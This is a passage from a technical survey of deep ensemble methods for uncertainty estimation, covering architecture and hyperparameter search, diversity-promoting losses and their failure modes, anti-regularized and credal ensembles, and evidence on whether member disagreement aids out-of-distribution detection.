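The second member need not be the second-best network, since a weaker one may correct more of the first member's mistakes. The greedy procedure also makes the search manageable. A pool of 400 networks contains more than $10^{19}$ possible ensembles of ten, but the procedure evaluates only 3,955 candidates.

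The simpler version, NES-RS, fills the pool by random search, while NES-RE uses evolution. NES-RE keeps a population of trained networks. At each step, it uses the greedy procedure to find a good ensemble within the population, picks a random member of that ensemble, and trains a copy with one change to the architecture. The new network replaces the oldest one in the population. Ordinary evolutionary search would instead copy the best single network in a random sample. Every network trained during the search stays in the pool for the final selection.

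Zaidi and colleagues relate the ensemble's loss to the quality and diversity of its members with two bounds. Let $p_m$ be the probability that member $m$ gives to the true class. Then

$$\min_m\,(-\ln p_m) \;\le\; -\ln\!\Big(\frac{1}{M}\sum_m p_m\Big) \;\le\; \frac{1}{M}\sum_m (-\ln p_m)$$

The left side is the loss of an "oracle" that picks the best member for each input, which requires knowing the true label. The average probability cannot exceed the highest one, so the ensemble cannot beat the oracle. The bound on the right follows from Jensen's inequality. For example, if three members assign probabilities of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2 to the true class, the oracle's loss is 0.22, the ensemble's is 0.69 and the members' average is 0.84.

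A low oracle loss, which the study treats as a sign of diversity, can also come from a set of bad members. Suppose there are ten classes and ten members, and each member predicts a different class with certainty, whatever the input. For every input, one member is right, so the oracle's loss is 0. The ensemble gives every class a probability of 0.1, so its loss is 2.3, which is no better than guessing. Adding a member can never raise the oracle's loss, however poor that member is.

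The table shows the error rates of ten-member ensembles on ordinary images and on images with the most severe level of corruption.

| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10, corrupted | CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-100, corrupted | Tiny ImageNet | Tiny ImageNet, corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble, published DARTS architecture | 10.0% | 42.9% | 30.9% | 68.5% | 39.1% | 71.6% |
| Deep ensemble, architecture from random search | 10.8% | 41.1% | 33.2% | 64.3% | 37.5% | 70.5% |
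| NES-RS | 9.4% | 38.0% | 30.7% | 62.4% | 37.4% | 69.9% |
| NES-RE | 9.4% | 37.4% | 30.4% | 61.4% | 37.0% | 70.2% |

NES also had a lower NLL than the deep ensembles, and on CIFAR-10 its ECE was up to 40% lower. For the tests on corrupted images, however, Zaidi and colleagues chose the NES members using validation images with other kinds of corruption. The deep ensemble from random search is the fairer comparison because it also had this advantage, while the DARTS architecture did not. NES-RE had a lower error on corrupted images than the random-search ensemble, by 3.7 points on CIFAR-10, 2.9 on CIFAR-100 and 0.3 on Tiny ImageNet.

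Part of the improvement comes from better members. On CIFAR-10, the DARTS members disagreed almost as much as the NES-RE members (0.932 against 0.943, relative to their error rates), but had a worse average NLL (0.513 against 0.493). The comparison with the random-search architecture is better evidence that diversity helps, because the random-search members had a better average NLL (0.438) than the NES-RE members but disagreed less (0.823).

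In a second set of experiments, Zaidi and colleagues used 15,625 architectures that other researchers had already trained, which let them build a deep ensemble from the single best architecture. With three members, this ensemble had a lower error rate than NES-RE on ordinary CIFAR-10 images (7.2% against 7.6%) but a higher one on CIFAR-100 (26.4% against 23.5%). Its error rate was also higher on a reduced version of ImageNet (49.9% against 47.9%), even though its members performed better on average.

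To test whether NES did better because it selects members from a large pool, which a standard deep ensemble doesn't do, Zaidi and colleagues applied the same greedy selection to networks with one architecture and different seeds on Tiny ImageNet. Selection helped the deep ensemble, but with 400 trained networks each, both versions of NES still had a lower NLL, and NES-RE did so with only 200.

The main drawback is the amount of training required. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, NES trained 400 networks to choose ten, 40 times as many as a deep ensemble of ten needs if a good architecture is already known. If not, the difference is much smaller, because finding one can itself require training hundreds of networks.

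### Varying the training settings

*Hyperparameter Ensembles for Robustness and Uncertainty Quantification* (Wenzel, Snoek and colleagues, 2020) keeps the architecture fixed and varies hyperparameters such as the dropout rate and weight decay. Its hyper-deep ensembles also vary the random seed. The method trains $\kappa$ networks with random hyperparameters and greedily selects $K$ of them. It then retrains each selected hyperparameter setting from $K$ random starts and selects greedily again from the results.

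This takes at most $\kappa + K^2$ training runs, or 116 if $\kappa$ is 100 and $K$ is 4. The final ensemble can mix settings, seeds or both, so an ordinary deep ensemble is one possible outcome. The selection can also pick the same network more than once, which gives that network more weight. Wenzel and colleagues report that hyper-deep ensembles beat deep ensembles on image classification, including with a wide residual network on CIFAR-100.

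"Hyperparameter Ensembles for Robustness and Uncertainty Quantification" also describes a version that takes less compute, the hyper-batch ensemble, which builds on BatchEnsemble. Each layer's weights depend on the hyperparameters as well as on the member's own vectors, so one training run can learn all the members and tune their hyperparameters. The hyper-batch ensemble outperformed BatchEnsemble in the paper's tests.

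*AutoDEUQ*, by Egele, Lusch and colleagues (2021), searches jointly over architectures and hyperparameters for regression problems. An evolutionary algorithm generates the architectures, while Bayesian optimisation sets the learning rate, batch size and optimiser, using earlier results to predict which settings are promising. The program saves 500 trained networks and greedily selects five. It separates aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty as a standard deep ensemble does.

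Egele and colleagues first tested this on a noisy sine curve with data only between −30 and −20 and between 20 and 30, so epistemic uncertainty should be high in the gap between those ranges. The full method's estimate rose towards the middle of the gap, while versions that varied only the architecture or only the hyperparameters gave estimates that were too low there. Selecting from 500 networks that differed only in their random seeds also worked poorly.

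More varied architectures did not always improve the uncertainty estimates. In a comparison of search methods, random search produced the least varied ensemble, with a variety score of 1.41, and the worst estimates. The default method scored 3.17. An alternative scored 3.49, but Egele and colleagues considered its uncertainty estimates too large. They judged these results from plots because the problem has no agreed correct value for epistemic uncertainty in the gap.

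AutoDEUQ had a lower NLL than a deep ensemble on eight of ten standard regression datasets. More accurate predictions can explain most of this improvement. Dividing all of a method's errors and predicted standard deviations by $r$ lowers its NLL by $\ln r$ without changing its calibration. On the protein dataset, the typical error fell from 4.71 to 3.52, which would lower the NLL by 0.29, and it actually fell by 0.35. On the concrete dataset, the same calculation gives a drop of 0.32, but the NLL fell by only 0.20.

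Egele and colleagues took the deep ensemble's results from the original paper, so AutoDEUQ used a search over 500 networks while the deep ensemble used a fixed design. The benchmark therefore supports searching for good networks but does not establish that combining them improves uncertainty estimates.

### Different heads on one trunk

In *Multi-headed Neural Ensemble Search*, Narayanan, Zela and colleagues (2021) reduce the computation needed for the search by giving the members a shared trunk and varying only the architecture of their heads. Most of the search methods they tried begin with every candidate operation in place, so each step of a head is a weighted mixture of operations such as different convolutions. Training alternates between the network's ordinary weights and the mixture weights, and the search ends by keeping the operations with the largest mixture weights.

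The loss is the heads' individual losses plus the loss of their average prediction. When updating the mixture weights, the program also rewards disagreement between the heads so they develop different architectures. The table compares three-member ensembles on CIFAR-100.

| Method | Parameters (millions) | Search time (GPU hours) | Error | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NES-RS | 4.0 | 15.2 | 19.75% | 0.021 |
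| Hyper-deep ensemble | 4.2 | 28.7 | 20.11% | 0.019 |
| Multi-headed search | 2.7 | 5.0 | 19.65% | 0.017 |

Multi-headed search gave similar results in a third of the time NES needed. However, the choice of head architectures may have contributed little to calibration, since even multi-headed ensembles with randomly chosen heads were generally better calibrated than a deep ensemble. The study did not test OOD detection, where a shared trunk is a greater disadvantage.

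With more heads, the methods that adjust the mixture weights by gradient descent often did worse than random search. Randomly chosen sets also performed more alike as the number of heads grew, so the exact architectures mattered less. Narayanan and colleagues expect little benefit from a complex search with more than five heads.

### Varied members or stronger members

A designer with a pool of trained networks can build an ensemble from the ones that differ most or from the best ones. Abe and colleagues tested both approaches in a 2023 study that also covers losses that reward disagreement. They used 31 architectures trained on CIFAR-10 and 92 trained on ImageNet, ranging from old designs such as AlexNet to much stronger ones such as DenseNet-161.

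The study compared heterogeneous ensembles, 1,050 for CIFAR-10 and 427 for ImageNet, with homogeneous ones, 22 for CIFAR-10 and 3 for ImageNet. Each heterogeneous ensemble had four members chosen at random from networks of similar performance. The study plotted each ensemble's NLL against the average NLL of its members and used the difference between the two, called the Jensen gap, to measure diversity.

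When their members were equally good, heterogeneous ensembles generally did slightly better than homogeneous ones. This agrees with what Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues found, although the ImageNet comparison had only three homogeneous ensembles, which is too few to be reliable.

The quality of the members mattered far more than their diversity. The best ensembles consisted of the strongest networks, although these made very similar predictions. For example, if four weak networks have an average NLL of 0.40 and a Jensen gap of 0.10, their ensemble's NLL is 0.30. Four strong networks with an average NLL of 0.25 and a gap of 0.04 would be less diverse, but their ensemble would have a lower NLL of 0.21. Abe and colleagues found the same pattern on corrupted ImageNet images and on a shifted version of CIFAR-10.

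When Abe and colleagues made the networks in a ResNet ensemble wider or deeper, diversity rose at first and the ensemble improved. Beyond a certain size, diversity fell, but the ensemble kept improving because the individual networks did. In random forests, by contrast, the best ensemble was also the most diverse.

This seems to conflict with Neural Ensemble Search (NES), which sometimes beat deep ensembles with stronger members. The results probably differ because the available networks did. Zaidi and colleagues chose from architectures built from the same kinds of parts, so a somewhat weaker member could easily compensate by correcting others. The networks in Abe and colleagues' pool differed much more in quality, and diversity could not make up for those differences. The greedy selection in NES can also handle both situations, because it is based only on the ensemble's loss and will select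 similar members if they are good enough.

### Atomic forces and highway traffic

Sometimes the different architectures already exist and training another copy would take too much computation. Liu, Wei and colleagues (2025) faced this problem in *Heterogeneous Ensemble Enables a Universal Uncertainty Metric for Atomistic Foundation Models*, which uses large networks that predict the forces between atoms. These networks approximate density functional theory (DFT), a slow quantum-mechanical calculation, and some were trained on more than 100 million atomic structures.

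Liu and colleagues combined eleven published models. For each structure, they find the atom on which model $k$'s predicted force lies furthest from the average prediction, then combine these distances across models:

$$U = \sqrt{\sum_k w_k \Big(\max_j \lVert F_{jk} - \bar F_j \rVert\Big)^2}$$

Here $F_{jk}$ is the force model $k$ predicts on atom $j$, $\bar F_j$ is the models' average, and the weight $w_k$ is inversely proportional to the model's typical error. Two models with typical errors of 0.05 and 0.20 have weights of 0.8 and 0.2.

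On more than a million test structures, the rank correlation between $U$ and the true force error was 0.87. Liu and colleagues had chosen the number of models using the same test set, which may have raised this figure slightly. Their results on other datasets are therefore a better test, and there the correlation was highest for metals and alloys (0.92), followed by inorganic compounds (0.88) and all other materials (0.82).

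The weights mattered, because with equal weights the correlation peaked at 0.82 with six models and fell as less accurate ones were added. To see how a weak member can spoil the score, suppose four members agree exactly and a fifth, weak one differs from them by $\delta$. The variance is then $4\delta^2/25$, or 1.4 if $\delta$ is 3 and 4 if $\delta$ is 5. A variance of 0.5 among the four good members would add only 0.4. Random variation in the weak member's error can therefore affect the score more than real disagreement among the good members.

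The study did not compare these models with a homogeneous ensemble, so it does not measure the benefit of mixing architectures. Orb, a single model that predicts its own confidence, also reached a rank correlation of 0.87. But its confidence score was less useful for catching the worst failures, because it made enormous errors on some structures with moderate confidence scores.

Averaging did not improve the force predictions either. The most accurate single model matched or beat the ensemble's average at nearly every level of selective prediction, so Liu and colleagues used the ensemble only to estimate uncertainty and took predictions from the best models. For tungsten, they trained a small, fast model on the structures with low uncertainty and ran DFT calculations only where uncertainty was high. This achieved similar accuracy with 4% of the usual DFT calculations.

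Chugh and Dorn (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Optimization for Physics-Aware Highway Trajectory Prediction*, compared homogeneous and heterogeneous ensembles directly. Their network uses three seconds of observations of a vehicle and its neighbours to predict the vehicle's path over the next five seconds. The homogeneous ensemble used one architecture with different seeds. The five members of the heterogeneous ensemble were the original network, two versions with wider layers in different places, one with more attention heads and one with a deeper decoder.

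The average error in position fell from 0.65 metres with the homogeneous ensemble to 0.58 with the heterogeneous one. Regions meant to contain the true position 95% of the time did so 25.2% of the time with the homogeneous ensemble and 42.4% with the heterogeneous one, so both were badly overconfident. Chugh and Dorn point out that the new members also differed in capacity, so their variety may not be the cause of the improvement. A later version that also predicted noise and used separate data to correct its regions reached 95.4%.

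The paper also reports that ECE fell from 0.25 to 0.08, but the lower value doesn't fit the coverage figures. Its ECE is the average gap between intended and actual coverage at 19 levels, from 5% to 95%. The region for a lower level lies inside the region for a higher one, so if actual coverage is 42.4% at the 95% level, it cannot be higher at any lower level. The ECE must then be at least 0.16.

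### Matching quality, capacity and search cost

None of these comparisons fully separates the effect of mixing architectures from the effects of better members, larger members or a longer search. An experiment could separate them by training, for example, four architectures with four seeds each. Grouping the 16 networks by architecture gives four homogeneous ensembles, and regrouping the same networks so that each ensemble has one of every architecture gives four heterogeneous ensembles.

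Every network appears once in each grouping, so the average member quality, capacity and training compute are identical. Any difference in the ensembles' average NLL must then come from the Jensen gap. In practice, a designer would use the best architecture rather than an average one, so a heterogeneous ensemble should also be tested against the best of the four homogeneous ensembles. The results of Abe and colleagues suggest that it often won't win if the architectures differ greatly in quality.

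If one method searches for its members, the other should also train the same number of networks and select from them using the same validation data, as in the Tiny ImageNet test by Zaidi and colleagues. Both methods should have access to any corrupted validation images.

Comparisons between mixed-architecture and single-architecture ensembles should also match calibration. Gillis and Trappenberg note that the apparent advantage of deep ensembles narrows once the members are properly calibrated. Members with different architectures can differ in how overconfident they are, so each member in both kinds of ensemble should receive its own temperature scaling before averaging.

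A test of an ensemble's uncertainty estimates should measure whether its members disagree more on inputs that the ensemble gets wrong and on kinds of input absent from its training data. Average disagreement is not enough, because one poor member can raise it on every input.

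## Training members to disagree

Different seeds, masks and architectures produce disagreement indirectly. A designer can also reward it directly by adding a term to the training loss that decreases as the members' predictions move apart. The benefit depends largely on which inputs the members disagree about. Disagreement is useful on an image that the ensemble would otherwise get wrong, but harmful on one that every member already classifies correctly.

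### Adding diversity to the loss

Most diversity losses have the form

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\ell(p_m, y) - \beta\, D(p_1, \dots, p_M)$$

where $D$ measures how much the members' predictions differ and $\beta$ sets its weight. With $\beta = 0$, this is the loss of an ordinary deep ensemble. Positive values encourage diversity and negative values discourage it. Each member's gradient now depends on the other members' predictions, so the members have to train together.

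For classification, the main choices of $D$ are:

- the Jensen gap, which is the amount by which averaging lowers the loss;
- the variance of the members' probabilities for the true class, with a scaling factor;
- the Jensen–Shannon divergence of the members from their average, which equals the mutual information;
- the average Jensen–Shannon divergence between each member and the mean of the others.

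The Jensen gap and the variance depend only on the probability of the true class. If two members predict (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) and (0.6, 0.1, 0.3) and the first class is right, both measures are zero, while both divergences are positive. An older method for regression, negative correlation learning, penalises correlation between the members' errors. Jeffares, Crabbé and colleagues (2023), in *Joint Training of Deep Ensembles Fails Due to Learner Collusion*, note that this is equivalent to rewarding variance, apart from a scaling factor.

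When $D$ is the Jensen gap, the objective becomes

$$\mathcal{L} = (1-\beta)\,\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\ell(p_m, y) + \beta\,\ell(\bar p, y)$$

so $\beta = 1$ trains only the averaged prediction. Suppose the correct value in a regression problem is 10 and two members predict $10+t$ and $10-t$. Their average squared error is $t^2$ and the ensemble's error is 0, so the objective is $(1-\beta)t^2$. With $\beta = 0.5$, the loss still pulls the members towards 10. With $\beta = 1$, every value of $t$ is equally good, and with $\beta = 1.5$ the loss falls without limit as the members move apart. Jeffares and colleagues prove that the objective has no lower limit for $\beta > 1$ whenever the underlying loss can grow without limit, as cross-entropy can.

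### Why training only the average fails

Lee and colleagues found that ensembles were less accurate when trained to minimise the loss of their averaged prediction than when their members were trained separately, even though the averaged prediction is what people use. With four networks on CIFAR-10, separate training gave an accuracy of 80.7%. Averaging the logits before computing the loss gave 79.3%, and averaging the probabilities gave 77.1%, about the same as a single network. On ImageNet, the accuracy of five networks similar to AlexNet fell from 59.9% to 49.8% when the loss used averaged probabilities, well below the 56.8% of one network.

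Jeffares and colleagues repeated the comparison on ImageNet with eight newer architectures. Joint training was worse for all eight, by 4.2 points (ResNet-34) to 13.6 points (SqueezeNet).

Lee and colleagues attribute the accuracy lost in joint training to the gradients. If the loss depends on the average of the logits, every member receives the same gradient at its output, which removes one source of difference between members. Jeffares and colleagues object that members receive different gradients when the loss uses averaged probabilities, yet this performs worse than averaging logits. Lee and colleagues attribute that additional loss of accuracy to numerical instability.

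The gradient for averaged probabilities suggests a further problem. At member $m$'s logits, it is

$$\frac{p_{m,y}}{\sum_i p_{i,y}}\,(p_m - \mathbf{y})$$

where $\mathbf{y}$ has a 1 for the true class and 0s elsewhere. Suppose one of two members gives the true class a probability of 0.99 and the other gives it 0.01. The second is badly wrong, but the gradient on its true-class logit has a size of only 0.01 × 0.99, or about 0.01. Minimising the average of the members' losses would give 0.495, about 50 times as much. Once one member gets an example right, joint training barely corrects the others. This is consistent with another finding by Jeffares and colleagues, that the members of jointly trained ensembles perform poorly on their own.

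### Members that offset each other

Jeffares and colleagues call their main explanation learner collusion. In the regression example, two members that both predict the right answer can shift their predictions by +5 and −5. Their diversity rises from 0 to 25, but the ensemble's prediction stays the same and the members have learned nothing new.

They looked for this effect in four regression datasets. As $\beta$ approached 1, diversity rose sharply, often far above the ensemble's squared error. They then subtracted each member's constant offset, which is its average difference from the ensemble over the whole dataset. This leaves the ensemble's prediction unchanged, but it typically removed about half of the diversity at $\beta = 1$. Offsets that vary between inputs could account for some of the rest. They also dropped random members at test time. This greatly increased the error when $\beta$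 was near 1 but had little effect at lower values, as expected if the members' errors had been cancelling out.

Disagreement from constant offsets is the same for every input, so it is useless as an uncertainty estimate. The jointly trained ensembles also overfitted more, with a much larger gap between training and test loss on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 than separately trained ensembles. The evidence for collusion is more direct in regression, where offsets can cancel exactly, than in classification.

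### The experiment with 574 ensembles

Most of the damage in these tests occurred near $\beta = 1$, so a smaller reward for diversity might still help. Abe and colleagues (2023) tested this by training 574 ensembles with the four diversity terms listed above, at a range of positive and negative weights. They used CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, Tiny ImageNet and ImageNet, with three members per ensemble on ImageNet and four on the other datasets. The small networks were LeNet and ResNet-8, and the large ones included ResNet-18, VGG-11, DenseNets and wide residual networks. Where they had enough repeated runs, they counted a change in accuracy as an improvement or a harm only if it exceeded two standard errors of the ordinary ensemble's accuracy.

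Encouraging diversity improved 73% of the 86 small-network ensembles. It worsened 61% of the 134 large-network ensembles, made no significant difference to 29% and improved only about 10%. The pattern was similar for most of the diversity terms:

| Diversity term | Small networks, improved | Small networks, worsened | Large networks, improved | Large networks, worsened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jensen gap | 74% | 0% | 9% | 68% |
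| Variance for the true class | 100% | 0% | 14% | 71% |
| Divergence from the average | 80% | 5% | 21% | 50% |
| Divergence from the other members | 43% | 48% | 3% | 58% |

On ImageNet, an ensemble of three ResNet-18s had an accuracy of 71.5% with no diversity term, 71.1% with a Jensen-gap weight of 0.5, and 70.2% with a weight of 0.9. Network size also mattered on a tabular forest dataset, where encouraging diversity harmed the largest of four fully connected networks on every measure, improved the smallest, and gave mixed results for the two in between.

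Discouraging diversity had roughly the opposite effect. It worsened 56% of the small-network ensembles, while about three quarters of the large-network ensembles did as well or better. Abe and colleagues suggest that penalising disagreement may reduce variance the way enlarging a network does, but they did not test this.

NLL, the Brier score and ECE followed the same pattern as accuracy. So did accuracy on CIFAR-10.1, a newer set of images from the same ten classes. The study did not measure how well the ensembles detect unknown classes, so a diversity loss could still improve OOD detection while making ordinary predictions worse.

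### Why correct, confident members get worse

If two members each give the true class a probability of 0.99, neither can become much more confident, so they can differ substantially only if at least one gets worse. If one falls to 0.5, the ensemble's NLL rises from 0.01 to 0.29.

Large networks make many confident, correct predictions. In an ensemble of ResNet-50s on ImageNet, about 55% of predictions had a confidence above 0.9, and about 95% of those were right. Small networks make more predictions that are wrong or have low confidence, so disagreement among members could improve more of them.

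A diversity loss would avoid this problem if it affected only the predictions that would otherwise be wrong. Abe and colleagues tested this by taking the test images on which the diversity-trained members disagreed most and checking how an ordinary ensemble classified them. The ordinary ensemble classified most of them correctly, for both small and large networks. This is not surprising, because a loss that could identify future mistakes would already be a nearly perfect error detector.

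Regression is an exception, because outputs have no upper limit and one member's overestimate can cancel another's underestimate. When Abe and colleagues trained large networks on CIFAR labels with squared error instead of cross-entropy, encouraging diversity improved 12 of 16 ensembles. A weight close to 1 is still not safe, because the same cancellation makes collusion possible.

Label smoothing, which trains a network towards targets slightly below 1 for the true class, should also help by making predictions less confident. It reduced the harm in their experiment, but the ensembles still got worse as the reward for diversity increased.

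Lee and colleagues studied a more extreme method, multiple choice learning, in which only the member with the lowest loss on an example learns from it. When they trained four CIFAR-10 networks this way, each specialized in some of the classes. At least one member was right on 93.1% of test images, compared with 89.8% for an ordinary ensemble, but the averaged prediction was right on only 28.4% because each member also made confident predictions on classes it had never learned to distinguish from its own. Adding the ordinary cross-entropy loss fixed this and raised accuracy to about 1% above that of a standard ensemble.

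### Disagreement away from the training data

The labels already determine the right answers for the training inputs, so rewarding members for disagreeing there works against the rest of the loss. Estimating uncertainty requires them to disagree on inputs for which the data provide little information.

Petrulionyte (2021), in *Improving Deep Ensembles for Better Deep Uncertainty Quantification*, tested two penalties computed on training data, one based on negative correlation and the other on the cross-entropy between pairs of members. Both could improve calibration on rotated, shifted or corrupted images if the penalty had the right weight. The best weight was hard to find because performance on ordinary validation images did not reliably predict performance on the altered ones.

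In *Maximizing Overall Diversity for Improved Uncertainty Estimates in Deep Ensembles* (2019), Jain, Liu and colleagues instead reward ensemble members for disagreeing across all possible inputs. They tested the method, MOD, on regression tasks that included 38 protein-DNA binding datasets. They report better predictions and calibration on out-of-distribution examples, with no loss of performance on in-distribution ones.

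*Repulsive Deep Ensembles are Bayesian* (D'Angelo and Fortuin, 2021) applies the repulsion described earlier for heads to complete networks. It does so because training networks separately finds several good solutions but does not guarantee a correct sample from the Bayesian posterior, the distribution over weights that the data support. Steger and colleagues explain that the repulsion can act on the weights, the internal features, the gradients with respect to the input, or the predictions. Repulsion between weights is the least direct, because networks with different weights can still make the same predictions.

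### Making the weights larger

de Mathelin, Deheeger and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Anti-Regularized Ensembles provide reliable out-of-distribution uncertainty quantification*, obtain disagreement without comparing the members at all. Their method, DARE, does the reverse of weight decay:

1. Choose a threshold $\tau$ for the training loss. In their regression tests, $\tau$ is 1.25 times the validation loss of an ordinary deep ensemble.
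2. While a member's loss on a batch is above $\tau$, train it as usual.
3. When the loss is at or below $\tau$, take a step that also increases the average of $\ln \theta_k^2$ over the member's weights $\theta_k$.

Weights can grow most where the training data hardly use them. For a linear model, let $s_k^2$ be the mean square of feature $k$ in the training data and $\theta_k^*$ the weight that fits the data exactly. If a weight varies between members with variance $\sigma_k^2$, it adds $s_k^2\sigma_k^2$ to the expected loss. Under simplifying assumptions, making the weights as large as the threshold allows gives

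$$\sigma_k^2 = \max\left(\frac{c}{s_k^2} - \theta_k^{*2},\; 0\right)$$

where $c$ grows with $\tau$. Suppose two features have mean squares of 1 and 0.01, both fitted weights are 0, and $c = 0.01$. The weights then have variances of 0.01 and 1. A familiar input with features (1, 0.1) gets a prediction variance of 0.02, while an unfamiliar one with features (1, 1) gets 1.01.

DARE failed at first on classification because larger weights produce larger logits, which the softmax turns into greater confidence on unfamiliar inputs. The researchers therefore removed the softmax, trained with squared error, and measured uncertainty by how far the outputs were from a perfect prediction of the chosen class. They compared five-member ensembles on Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10. For CIFAR-10, the members were fully connected networks that shared one pretrained trunk.

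| Method | Clothing accuracy | AUROC, digits | AUROC, CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 accuracy | AUROC, house numbers | AUROC, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ensemble | 89.2% | 0.627 | 0.897 | 91.8% | 0.909 | 0.864 |
| Negative correlation | 86.1% | 0.689 | 0.915 | 91.7% | 0.913 | 0.863 |
| MOD | 88.7% | 0.608 | 0.894 | 91.7% | 0.913 | 0.863 |
| Repulsive ensemble | 89.1% | 0.709 | 0.901 | 91.8% | 0.912 | 0.864 |
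| Ordinary ensemble, squared error | 88.6% | 0.930 | 0.965 | 91.7% | 0.859 | 0.777 |
| DARE | 87.2% | 0.974 | 0.977 | 91.8% | 0.926 | 0.827 |

MOD and repulsion reduced accuracy only slightly but barely improved detection. Repulsion's gain on digits is no larger than the variation between runs. MOD may have done poorly because it rewards disagreement on random pixels, which look nothing like photographs.

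Most of DARE's gains on the clothing task came from switching to squared error and the new uncertainty score. That change alone raised the AUROC for digits from 0.627 to 0.930, and the larger weights added another 0.044. Accuracy was 2 points lower than with the ordinary ensemble. On CIFAR-10, DARE kept its accuracy and was slightly better than the ordinary ensemble at detecting house numbers, but worse at detecting CIFAR-100 images, which are more similar to CIFAR-10.

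The evidence from regression is better. In a vehicle-counting task on traffic-camera images, DARE lowered NLL from 6.04 to 3.64 on images from new cameras, while the repulsive ensemble reached 5.05. DARE also lowered NLL when a large bus blocked the view (from 3.66 to 2.99), but raised it when water blurred the lens (from 2.25 to 2.33) and on images from familiar cameras (from 1.03 to 1.18).

### Training members for different shifts

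A credal ensemble represents its uncertainty as a set of plausible probability distributions instead of one average. *Learning Credal Ensembles via Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Wang, Faza and colleagues, February 2026) describes CreDRO, a method that gives each member a different assumption about how far future data will differ from the training data.

Each member learns from a different share of each batch, made up of the examples on which its own loss is highest. With five members, the shares are 50%, 62.5%, 75%, 87.5% and 100%, so in a batch of 128 the first member learns from its 64 highest-loss examples. High-loss examples may come from groups that are rare in the training data but could be more common later.

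For a new input, each class gets an interval from the lowest to the highest probability that any member gives it. The credal score, which measures epistemic uncertainty, is the difference between the highest and lowest entropy of any distribution that fits within all the intervals. For the opposed pair, (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9), this is 0.693 − 0.325 = 0.368, the same as the mutual information. If four members predict (0.9, 0.1) and one predicts (0.1, 0.9), mutual information falls to 0.248 but the credal score stays at 0.368. A single dissenting member therefore raises the credal score as much as an even split does, which is useful when the dissent reflects something unusual in the input but misleading when that member is just inaccurate.

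Wang and colleagues trained 20 ResNet-18s on CIFAR-10 and tested five kinds of OOD image. Compared with an ordinary deep ensemble, CreDRO raised AUROC on all five, for example from 0.948 to 0.974 on house numbers and from 0.889 to 0.911 on ImageNet photographs. The results for CIFAR-100 separate the effect of the training from that of the score:

| Training | AUROC with mutual information | AUROC with the credal score |
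|---|---|---|
| Ordinary deep ensemble | 0.906 | 0.916 |
| Hardest examples | 0.916 | 0.925 |

Each change contributed about half of the improvement. The deep ensemble might have done better with total entropy.

CreDRO's averaged prediction was also more accurate, at 96.4% of test images compared with 95.7% for the deep ensemble, and ECE fell from 0.005 to 0.004. Training took about 5% longer. This result differs from what Abe and colleagues found with diversity losses, probably because CreDRO never rewards a member for moving away from a correct answer. It only changes which examples each member's training emphasizes.

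It is less clear that the members' disagreement reflects different degrees of shift. Wang and colleagues raised the minimum share of each batch that a member trains on from 50% to 90%, and AUROC changed by less than 0.01 on every OOD dataset. Skipping the easiest examples may therefore matter more than preparing for a large shift.

Concentrating on hard examples could also make members learn from wrong labels. When Wang and colleagues randomly changed 20% of the training labels, CreDRO still detected house numbers better than a deep ensemble with the same credal score (0.889 against 0.837). An earlier credal ensemble, CreDE, detected clothing better than CreDRO did (0.933 against 0.898). On tissue images from hospitals and scanners absent from the training data, CreDRO gave the best selective prediction of the three methods tested, while CreDE became less accurate as it declined more cases.

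Hofman, Damke and colleagues (2026), in *probly*, test another credal ensemble, CreRL, on a larger scale. CreRL diversifies its members but keeps only those that fit the training data well enough. On ImageNet, both CreRL and an ordinary deep ensemble clearly beat a single network at detecting textures and nature photographs.

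## Whether disagreement adds anything a larger network lacks

The usual case for deep ensembles is that training constrains the members' predictions near the training data but not elsewhere. The members should therefore agree on familiar inputs and disagree on unfamiliar ones, which would give an ensemble a warning signal that a single network lacks. But an ensemble also predicts better than a typical member, and so does a larger network. If a larger network's predictions also become less confident on those unfamiliar inputs, a designer could use the extra computation to enlarge the network instead.

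### Disagreement among equally uncertain inputs

In "Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?" (2022), Abe and colleagues trained five-member ensembles for each of ten architectures on CIFAR-10 and three on ImageNet. They compared results on the ordinary test images with results on shifted ones. The shifted images came from CIFAR-10.1 and ImageNetV2, which are new test sets collected by repeating the original procedures; from CINIC-10, which has the same classes as CIFAR-10 but takes its pictures from ImageNet; and from sets that add artificial blur, fog or noise.

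The variance between members was higher on the shifted images, as the usual argument predicts. The members' own average uncertainty was higher too, so Abe and colleagues compared ordinary and shifted images on which it was equal. The difference in expected variance then almost disappeared, falling to about 1% in their main examples. They also shuffled the two sets of images to find how large a difference chance alone would produce, and in many cases the real difference was no larger. The exceptions, such as a DenseNet on the most severe noise, were not consistent across architectures or corruptions.

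Disagreement can rise overall without rising at any given level of uncertainty. Suppose the variance between members' predictions is 0.01 on easy images and 0.10 on hard ones, and that 90% of ordinary images are easy but only 60% of shifted ones are. The average variance is 0.019 on ordinary images and 0.046 on shifted ones. The ensemble disagrees more than twice as much on shifted images only because more of them are hard.

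The same comparison can detect an extra signal where one exists. Abe and colleagues fitted a Gaussian process to 25 points between 0 and 5, with noise that varied along the line. The model's epistemic variance was much higher between −5 and 0, where there were no data, than between 0 and 5, even at points with equal noise.

Once the members' average uncertainty is known, disagreement adds almost nothing to telling these shifted images from ordinary ones. Unfamiliarity may still affect disagreement, because if blur makes every member less certain and also drives their predictions apart, holding the members' uncertainty fixed hides both effects. The comparison also doesn't test whether disagreement helps find errors within either set of images. The average is taken over five networks, so a single network has only a noisier version of it.

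All these shifts kept the same classes. A blurred image of a cat still has a correct label, and its features may resemble those of a difficult but familiar one. Results could differ for images that belong to none of the known classes.

### Inputs from unseen classes

In *On the Usefulness of Deep Ensemble Diversity for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Xia and Bouganis (2022) trained five ResNet-50s on 200 ImageNet classes and tested them on nine sets of out-of-distribution (OOD) images, including closely related ImageNet classes, wildlife, textures, medical images and random noise. The table gives the average AUROC over the nine sets, and the share of OOD images that a detector accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of familiar ones.

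| Score | AUROC | OOD images accepted | Wildlife images accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy of a single network | 0.860 | 62.1% | 59.2% |
| Total entropy of the ensemble | 0.882 | 58.0% | 57.2% |
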